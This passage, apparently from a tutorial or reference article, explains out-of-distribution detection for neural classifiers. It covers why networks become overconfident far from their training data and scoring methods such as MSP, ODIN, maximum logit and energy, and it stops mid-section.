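# Out-of-distribution detection as a basis for model abstention

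## What an unfamiliar input is and how a detector leads a model to decline it

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning concerned with identifying inputs that are unlike the data a model learned from. Its main use is abstention, in which the model declines to answer, or passes the input to a person or another system, instead of guessing. Statisticians have looked for outliers for many decades, but the name is newer. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the name to 2017. Most of the research since then concerns classifiers, which sort inputs (usually pictures) into a fixed list of classes.

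A classifier with a fixed list of answers will choose one even when all of them are wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that is then given a picture of an aeroplane. It will label the aeroplane a cat or a dog, perhaps with high confidence.

### From a picture to a refusal

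Inside the classifier, successive layers of computation reduce the picture to a vector of numbers in the last hidden layer, the features. One further layer computes the logits from the features: a raw number for each class, of any size or sign. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the aeroplane produces a logit of 2.8 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". The exponentials are about 16.4 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives 91% for "dog" and 9% for "cat". The two percentages always sum to 100%, so the model cannot assign any probability to "neither". The figure for "dog" can be high because training rewarded only features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may share one that counts towards "dog" while otherwise looking nothing like a dog.

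A detector adds a check beside the classifier:

1. Compute a score for the input, where a higher score means more familiar.
2. Compare the score with a threshold that someone fixed in advance.
3. If the score is above the threshold, let the classifier's answer through; otherwise abstain.

The simplest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top class. The aeroplane scores 0.91, so the model answers "dog" with a threshold of 0.90 and abstains with a threshold of 0.95. But the higher threshold would also make the model abstain on a badly lit photograph of a real dog, which might score 0.93.

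Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use a threshold rule of this kind and send every accepted picture unchanged through the original network, so the detector can withhold an answer but not improve it. What happens after a refusal depends on the setting. A food classifier can reject the selfies that users upload, an example from Yang and colleagues, whereas a self-driving car has to warn the driver and hand over control.

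### Unfamiliar relative to what

"Unfamiliar" means nothing until someone states a reference set. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as that set, which is usually the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. The aeroplane is OOD for a collection of pet photographs and ID for a collection of vehicles. (For a language model that trained on nearly everything, even stating the reference set is hard.)

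Liang and colleagues define the task formally. Training pictures come from a distribution $P$, other pictures come from a distribution $Q$, and the two are mixed at test time. A hidden variable $Z$ records which distribution each picture came from, and the detector has to guess $Z$ from the picture alone. This definition is clean, but it does not identify a property to look for in a single picture. The same photograph of a dog could come from either distribution, in which case its pixels do not determine $Z$.

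Somebody has to choose how far a source can drift before its inputs count as OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network on brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 93.7% of the original test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4, but these figures don't determine where the images become OOD. Guérin and colleagues argue that, strictly, only the training images are indisputably ID. The choice of distance measure adds to the difficulty, because an image can be close to the others pixel by pixel but far from them in a network's feature space, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

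The brightened images are a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the right answers are still among the known ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define it as a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, while $p(y|x)$, the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. Their example is a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. A blurred camera or more fog than the designers planned for can cause the same kind of shift.

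Under semantic shift, by contrast, the right answer is not among the classes the model knows. The aeroplane is an example, and greater robustness would not help the cat-and-dog classifier label it correctly. Engineers mostly want a model to cope with covariate shift and to decline under semantic shift, so most research on OOD detection concerns new classes. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions by defining OOD inputs more broadly, as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A hospital, for example, might prefer a classifier that refuses any scan that deviates from the ones it trained on, even where it would probably have been right. The border between the two kinds of shift is also not perfectly sharp. Brightening a picture of a dog far enough turns it into a white square, and it is hard to say at what point "dog" stops being the right answer.

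Researchers often divide semantic shift by degree. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the reference data, as a fox resembles the cats and dogs, while far OOD inputs plainly differ from it, as the aeroplane does. The fox is usually harder to detect because telling it apart takes fine detail that the classifier may never have needed. But "far" describes how different an input looks to a person, and the classifier's score may not reflect that difference, as the aeroplane's 91% shows.

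In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) argue that the standard definition of OOD data, "drawn from a different distribution", is too loose. They warn that it may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For the pet classifier, these might be the same photographs darkened, pet photographs from another country, everything that is neither a cat nor a dog, and computer-generated noise. A detector that catches the noise perfectly may be useless on the darkened photographs, and it may be wrong to want it to catch them. I think anyone reporting a result on OOD data should state which shift they tested.

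### Three separate reasons to abstain

A model may have good reason to abstain when the input is unfamiliar, when the input is familiar but ambiguous, or when the answer is likely to be wrong. These conditions often coincide, but each can also occur alone. For example, the aeroplane is unfamiliar, and any answer the pet classifier gives for it is also wrong.

An input can be unfamiliar without being hard to classify. A photograph of a cat in strong glare may be unlike anything in the training set and still obviously show a cat. When photographs were mildly brightened, by a factor of 2, the network still labelled four in five correctly, so a detector that rejected them as unfamiliar would discard mostly correct answers.

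Li and colleagues studied ambiguity using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, many of which contain objects from several classes. They used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that networks were markedly less certain about them than about ordinary ImageNet photographs, even though both come from the source the networks trained on. The network's answer can still be correct. If a photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse, either name is right when the scoring accepts both, but ambiguity can lead to error when only one official label counts. Li and colleagues call doubt about which known label applies "label uncertainty" and distinguish it from doubt about whether the input is in-distribution.

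Errors on familiar inputs are common enough to appear even in the training data. The network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Some of those images may be ambiguous, but Hodge and colleagues give a clearer example. The developers of a traffic-sign detector choose the training settings with the best overall score, but the resulting model has not learned one particular sign. The model gets that sign wrong even though it is in the data and a human driver would read it at a glance. Hodge and colleagues distinguish this case from a rare sign with too few training images and from a Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market.

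Guérin and colleagues measured how much the difference between unfamiliarity and error matters in practice by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew the source of every test image. They paired each of three image collections with nine OOD sets and ran two networks on every pair. In the 18 trials where the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them mistakes on ID images. It missed more under covariate shift, where it also rejected many correct answers.

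The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on how many inputs are unfamiliar. If 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and a network errs on 5% of the remaining 9,900, the new classes account for 100 errors and the familiar inputs for 495. A perfect OOD detector catches 100 of these 595 errors, or about 17%.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they catch, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. It is a good standard where labels exist, but new inputs in deployment have no labels, and their unfamiliarity may be the only warning available. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) treat the approaches as complementary. For a system that finds the runway in images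 taken during landing, they propose separate monitors for inputs outside the specified operating conditions, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model is unreliable.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

Two measures recur throughout the literature, and both can be computed from a small invented example. In the example, the cat-and-dog classifier receives ten pictures, five from the source of its training data and five from elsewhere. The detector scores each picture by MSP, which cannot fall below 0.5 when there are two classes.

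| Picture | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | ID | 0.99 |
| Cat | ID | 0.97 |
| Dog | ID | 0.94 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.91 |
| Cat | ID | 0.88 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.75 |
| Lorry | OOD | 0.70 |
| Cat and dog together | ID | 0.62 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.58 |
| Random noise | OOD | 0.51 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The top three ID pictures each beat all five OOD pictures, which makes 15 wins. The cat at 0.88 loses to the aeroplane and beats the other four, and the picture of a cat and dog together beats only the teapot and the noise. That makes 21 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 84%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

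Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID pictures, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be just below 0.62. The detector then also accepts the aeroplane, the fox and the lorry, so FPR95 is 3 out of 5, or 60%. This high rate is mostly due to one ID picture, the cat and dog together. Without it, the threshold could rise to just below 0.88, the detector would wrongly accept only the aeroplane, and FPR95 would drop to 20% while AUROC rose to 95%.

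The two measures can also give quite different impressions of a real detector. Liang and colleagues report that plain MSP, on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped pictures from another collection, reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Its FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that it accepted more than a third of the OOD pictures.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It is easy to misread because the "positives" are the in-distribution inputs. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepted, whereas with smoke detectors or medical tests it is a false alarm. If the OOD pictures were the positives, the threshold would have to sit just above 0.91 to catch all five. The detector would then wrongly reject two of the five ID pictures, so the same scores would give 40% instead of 60%. Both conventions are in use. Guérin and colleagues, for example,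 treat the inputs a detector should reject as the positives when they count the errors it catches. AUROC is the same under either convention, as long as one reverses the direction of the score along with the labels.

Both numbers also depend on which ID and OOD test sets are used. Mukhoti (2023) notes in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* that any point outside the training distribution can count as OOD. The possible OOD inputs are therefore infinite, and every test has to use a limited set to represent them. The choice of ID inputs also affects the result. When Li and colleagues kept only the ImageNet photographs with several valid labels and compared them with pictures of classes outside ImageNet's list, the AUROC of scores based on the classifier's uncertainty was only around 60%.

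## Why networks can be confident far from their training data

The cat-and-dog classifier gave the aeroplane a confidence of 91%. In ReLU networks, a common type, some inputs can bring confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such inputs exist in almost every direction, if one goes far enough. In later experiments on realistic pictures, however, confidence tended to fall as the pictures became less familiar. Both results are right, and a designer needs to know which applies to the inputs the detector will receive.

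### Following a ray away from the data

ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit". Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum $t$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, t)$, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants. The patterns of on and off units therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and in region $r$ the vector of logits is

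$$f(x) = V^r x + a^r,$$

where the matrix $V^r$ has one row for each class and $a^r$ is a vector of constants. A function of this kind is called piecewise affine.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin, and the proof follows the network's output along it:

1. The ray ends in a single region. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot come back. There are finitely many regions, so the ray has to enter a last one and stay there.
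2. In that last region the logit gap between classes $k$ and $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V^r$ for class $k$. The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed.
3. The class with the largest product $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other class without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

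A one-dimensional example shows how quickly confidence can rise away from the training data. Suppose a two-class network takes a single number $x$, its training examples lie near $x = 1$ for class A and $x = -1$ for class B, and A's logit exceeds B's by $3x$. The network's confidence in class A is $1/(1 + e^{-3}) = 0.953$ at $x = 1$ and 0.9999 at $x = 3$, where there are no training examples. A maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold of 0.95 would reject inputs between about −0.98 and 0.98 and accept all others, however far they are from the training data.

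The theorem's conditions are mild. No region's matrix may have two identical rows, because the gap between those two classes' scores would stay constant. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition unless its output were constant. "Almost every direction" excludes only those in which two classes tie exactly for the lead.

The condition that matters in practice is that inputs can grow without bound. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how far one has to go anyway, by multiplying random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images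 still received a confidence above 95%. (Training on noise images made high confidence harder to reach but did not remove the limit.)

Other inputs, such as length and time, have no natural upper limit. Entering a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the value 1,000 times larger. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that predict a disease score from brain scans and time, and finds that predictions can reach their limiting distribution just a few years beyond the observed time points.

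### Which networks and remedies escape

Many current networks use smoother units than ReLU, and GELU is a popular choice. A GELU network can grow without bound in both directions even though each unit flattens out on one side. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small GELU networks to the curve $x^2$ and found that 14 of 15 grew this way, because left-facing units produce one tail and right-facing units produce the other. This was a regression task, with no softmax, but the same sort of growth drives logits apart.

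Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size for each input, makes more difference. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of a trained, infinitely wide, fully connected network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. This prevents confidence from tending to 1, but confidence can still be very high, since a logit gap that levels off at 10 gives 99.995%.

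Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 10$, the gap in the example becomes $0.3x$, and the confidence at $x = 1$ drops to 0.574. But the confidence rises to 0.953 at $x = 10$ and still tends to 1 as $x$ grows. Dividing by a constant only stretches the confidence curve, and with two classes it cannot change which of two inputs scores higher. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs also fails on inputs far from the training data, because their confidence is high.

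Hein and colleagues contrast all this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training point, the bumps vanish, so the logits approach zero and each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. If the gap in the example were $3e^{-(x-1)^2}$ instead of $3x$, the confidence would still be 0.953 at $x = 1$ but only 0.514 at $x = 3$. So some classifiers do have low confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues left obtaining the same guarantee for a class of neural networks as an open problem.

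### Uncertain weights

One answer is to stop treating the trained weights as exact. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer alone, with mean $\mu$ at the trained values and covariance $\Sigma$. They obtain $\Sigma$ from the curvature of the training objective: a weight that could change a good deal without making the fit worse gets a large variance. Averaging the two-class prediction over this distribution gives, to a close approximation, a confidence of $\sigma(|z(x)|)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and

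$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)}}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector. The numerator is the ordinary logit gap, and the denominator grows with the uncertainty about that gap. The denominator is always positive, so $z$ has the same sign as the logit gap, and with two classes every input keeps its predicted class. Far along a ray, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant and confidence levels off below 1.

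How far short depends on the variance. In the example $\phi(x) = x$ and $\mu = 3$, so with a weight variance of $s^2$ the limit of $z$ is $3/(s\sqrt{\pi/8})$. The limiting confidence is 0.99 for a variance of 1 and 0.83 for a variance of 9. "Bounded below 1" need not mean low, then, and buying a lower limit with a larger variance has a price: at $x = 1$, in the middle of class A's training data, the variance of 9 cuts confidence from 0.953 to 0.80. (More training data also tends to shrink the variance, which pushes the limit back up.)

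In this example confidence keeps rising with distance, so a detector based on confidence would still rank distant inputs as the most familiar. Real networks have many features, and the Gaussian can be wide in directions that the training data did not determine. Kristiadi and colleagues tested the repair on noise images multiplied by 100. For a network that separates two CIFAR-10 classes, it lowered average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised AUROC from 11.3% to 99.5%.

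The proof covers only two classes, and results with ten classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell to 17.4%, but the MNIST network's stayed at 99.9%, and its AUROC was 9.6%, far worse than guessing. A version with uncertainty in all layers takes more computation, but it lowered the MNIST network's average confidence to 55.6%.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of features. With finitely many features, the variance of a logit grows with the square of distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only in proportion to distance, no faster than the logit itself. They therefore add a random function with mean zero, built from infinitely many ReLU features spaced outwards from the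 data. More of these features become active as an input moves away from the data, so the variance grows with the cube of distance. The denominator of $z$ then grows faster than the numerator, and the probability of each of the $C$ classes tends to $1/C$.

The extension needs no retraining and leaves the network's average output unchanged. The table applies each remedy to the same example. The infinite-feature row uses a simplified version that adds a variance of $x^3$ to a weight variance of 1.

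| Confidence at | $x=1$ | $x=3$ | $x=10$ | $x=100$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.953 | 0.9999 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | 1 |
| Temperature of 10 | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.953 | >0.9999 | 1 |
| Weight variance 1 | 0.927 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.99 |
| Weight variance 9 | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.83 |
| Infinite features | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.617 | 0.5 |
| Radial basis function | 0.953 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

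The values in the infinite-feature row fall slowly, and the value at $x = 3$ is still slightly higher than at $x = 1$. Kristiadi and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in their extension, which in its basic form barely affects uncertainty near the data. When they also applied it to the hidden layers and tuned it with noise images, FPR95 averaged over five OOD test sets fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10.

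### An extra class that outgrows the others

A more direct remedy gives the network an additional class for "none of these". An ordinary extra class carries no guarantee, because its logit also grows in a straight line and any class with a steeper one will beat it. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, compute the extra logit from squared features instead:

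$$z_{K+1}(x) = w^\top \phi(x)^2 + b, \qquad \text{every entry of } w \text{ positive}$$

Each feature is squared separately. If the features grow, the extra logit grows faster than any of the $K$ ordinary ones. Rashid and colleagues proved that the confidence in an ordinary class then cannot converge to 1, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks they proved, under a condition like Hein's, that the extra class has the highest probability far enough along almost every ray.

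The guarantee does not specify how far out the extra class overtakes the others. If the ordinary logits in the example are $3x$ and 0, and the extra one is $0.5x^2 - 3$, the extra class overtakes class A only at about $x = 6.9$. At $x = 5$, the network still gives class A a probability of 99.6%. The crossing point depends on the weights $w$ and $b$, which Rashid and colleagues learn from an auxiliary set of unfamiliar pictures.

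Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on noise scaled by 10,000 and on six sets of more realistic inputs, mostly photographs but also ordinary noise. Results are reported as FPR95, where lower is better.

| Method | Noise scaled by 10,000 | Six realistic sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |
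| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure on an extra set of unfamiliar examples, did well on the realistic sets and failed completely on the scaled noise. The Gaussian mixture did the reverse, so solving one problem evidently does little for the other. The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five runs with an error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce. Without the square, success depends on which straight line happens to be steepest.

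*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) provides a related guarantee by combining the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The combined model's confidence provably decreases far from the training data.

### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied how networks behave under shifts that occur in practice or can be simulated with pixel values in the normal range. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on blurred or noisy pictures, sketches, skin photographs from other countries and reviews by other customers. They measured the size of each shift by how easily a small separate model could learn to tell the test inputs from the training inputs.

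As the shift grew, predictions moved towards the best constant guess, the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The customer review dataset is weaker evidence than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the network got wrong, and wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence.

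Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training shapes each layer's weights to respond to the small number of directions along which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input tends to produce activity outside these directions, so each layer passes on less of it and the signal shrinks through the network. By the last layers, the features have a small norm (their overall length as a vector), and the output depends mainly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced something close to the best single guess for all inputs.

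*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports the first part, reporting that the features of OOD inputs cluster near the origin instead of along the boundaries between classes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a similar collapse in tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that make predictions about the rows of a table. It derives that these models give the same prediction for all far-OOD inputs, under an assumption about how their attention layers treat such inputs.

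The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues made small adversarial changes to images of digits, chosen to mislead the network, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. This is probably because the search for such changes finds inputs that line up with the weights. A network that estimates age from faces was also an exception, even without adversarial changes. It reverted to the constant guess on blurred pictures but predicted ever higher ages on pictures with speckled "impulse" noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

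### Why both results hold

Within one region the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, where $\alpha Vx$ depends on the input and $a$ does not. Hein and colleagues let $\alpha$ grow until $\alpha Vx$ is much larger than $a$. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, the pixel values stay in their usual range while the pattern changes. The input-dependent part then shrinks through the layers, and constants dominate the logits. Their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, which excludes unlimited scaling. Rocha and colleagues also conclude that each result is correct in its own regime.

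A network can move towards a constant guess and still be very confident. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. The drop is in the right direction, but a constant guess would have a confidence of 10%. When they searched close to noise images for the versions with the highest confidence, the average reached 100%, so limiting the size of inputs does not protect against someone who chooses them.

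A designer may not need a sophisticated score to detect inputs that are simply too large. Checking that every raw value lies within the range of the training data catches the length in millimetres before the network runs. This check would miss the aeroplane, because its pixel values fall within the same range as those in images of dogs.

### Making abstention the default

If unfamiliar inputs push a network towards a constant guess, designers can choose a training task that makes this guess an abstention. Kang and colleagues let a network either pick a class or abstain, with a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it with a squared-error loss to predict the reward of each option, and it then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

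If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −4 and abstaining earns 0, then always choosing the same one of ten equally common classes earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average. The best constant prediction of the reward is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. A network that reverts to this prediction abstains, because abstaining has the highest predicted reward. On four datasets, the network abstained more often as the inputs shifted further from the training data, and the amount by which it out-earned an ordinary classifier grew.

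The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it had no way to abstain. It could have abstained whenever its MSP was below 0.8. If the top class has probability $p$, answering earns $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. Reversion would lower the MSP on unfamiliar inputs as well. Kang and colleagues used this kind of threshold for their upper bound, after calibrating the classifier on the shifted data, and did not present their own method as the best available.

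The design also depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of a clinic's training scans are healthy, always answering "healthy" has an expected reward of $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, which beats abstaining, so a network that reverted to its constant guess would call every strange scan healthy. An ordinary classifier would do the same with 90% confidence. With these rewards, abstention is the default only if no class makes up more than 80% of the training data. A designer with a more lopsided dataset would have to rebalance it or raise the penalty for a wrong answer.

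## Scores read from a classifier's outputs

Only someone who controls a network's training can train it to prefer abstention. More often the classifier is already trained, and the detector has to use what it computes. The scores below are "post-hoc", meaning they don't change the trained weights. Most use only the logits, and the later ones adjust the features first.

### Maximum softmax probability

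MSP is the largest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. Computing it requires one pass through the network and no extra data, and only the threshold needs tuning. It also works when a classifier returns its probabilities without the logits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a baseline for others to beat and tested it on images, text and speech. A network trained on CIFAR-10 separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. A network that labels parts of speech, trained on newswire, managed 80% against tweets and only 61% against weblogs. (Hendrycks and Gimpel mark the weblogs as atypically close to the training data.)

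The probabilities themselves were often far too high. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, yet MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because a detector uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the leading logit is 4.5 above nine equal others for a noise image, and 8 above them for a real digit. The confidences are then 91% and 99.7%. Noise has no correct digit, so 91% is meaningless as a probability of being right, but it is still lower than 99.7%. A designer who takes the score literally and accepts everything above 90% will accept the noise, whereas a threshold chosen from the scores of real digits could reject it.

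MSP responds to both likely errors and unfamiliar inputs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it for detecting both. The two tasks can interfere with each other. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ID images with only 67.7%.

### ODIN: a high temperature and a small push

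ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues introduced, makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, and it alters the picture slightly before scoring it:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The procedure is:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute $S(x;T)$.
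2. Work backwards through the network to find, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the score.
3. Move every pixel by the small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction.
4. Run the altered picture through the network and use $S(\tilde{x};T)$ as the score.

The temperature can change the ranking only when there are at least three classes. At $T = 1$, the softmax depends mostly on the top class's closest rivals. At a very large $T$, the ranking depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. For example, a ten-class network might give a picture of a dog a logit of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, and give a strange picture a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the rest. MSP is 0.73 for the dog and 0.94 for the strange picture, so it wrongly ranks the strange picture higher. The average gaps are 9 and 5, so the dog ranks higher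 at a very large $T$. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in a real CIFAR-10 image of a dog, where the "cat" logit was close to the top and the "car" and "truck" logits were far below. The benefit levels off above a temperature of about 100. Salehi and colleagues point out that temperature scaling for calibration uses much lower temperatures.

The push works because the score tends to be more sensitive to pixel changes for in-distribution images. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ raises $\log S$ by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the summed absolute gradient. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images usually had larger gradients than OOD images with the same score, so the same push raises their scores more.

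With $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0012$, ODIN had an FPR95 of 4.3% on the pair of image collections for which MSP's was 34.7%. The gain was smaller with a different network (38.9% to 23.4%), and smaller still for near OOD inputs. When a network trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 had to reject the other 20, FPR95 only fell from 84.1% to 81.1%.

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image, as well as access to the network's gradients. Tuning is more of a problem, because someone deploying a detector rarely has a sample of the inputs it will have to reject. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD test set and chose the temperature and perturbation size $\varepsilon$ that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) still removes the dependence by searching for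 $\varepsilon$ without OOD data.

### Maximum logit

A simpler way to avoid penalising inputs that fit several classes is to use the largest logit, $\max_k z_k$, without applying the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that this matters when a network has many similar classes. If ten breeds of dog fit a photograph equally well, each gets a probability of at most 10%, and MSP flags an ordinary dog as unfamiliar. The largest logit can stay high however many breeds fit the photograph.

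The results fit the argument. With CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 90.08% to 90.22%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it rose from 85.2% to 87.2%, and with Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, from 76.0% to 85.8%. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one picture, where the class probabilities need not sum to one. Forcing a softmax onto such a network to use MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6 points.

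The maximum logit takes as little compute as MSP and needs no tuning, but it requires the logits. These can't be recovered from the probabilities, because adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability the same. ODIN's temperature-scaled probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) write in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the key to ODIN turned out to be a return from softmax scores to the logits. This is only partly right, because at a high temperature ODIN's ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit, but not on the average itself. ODIN then ranks inputs the same way as the maximum logit if the average logit is the same for every input.

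### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into one number, which they call the energy by analogy with physics. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses its negative:

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This is a smooth version of the maximum logit. It is never smaller than the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The exact relation between the three scores is

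$$-E(x) = \max_k z_k - \log \text{MSP}(x)$$

MSP is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and subtracting it raises the score of inputs that several classes fit. Three invented logit vectors show the consequences. The ODIN column gives the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which determines ODIN's ranking at a high temperature when the input is not perturbed.

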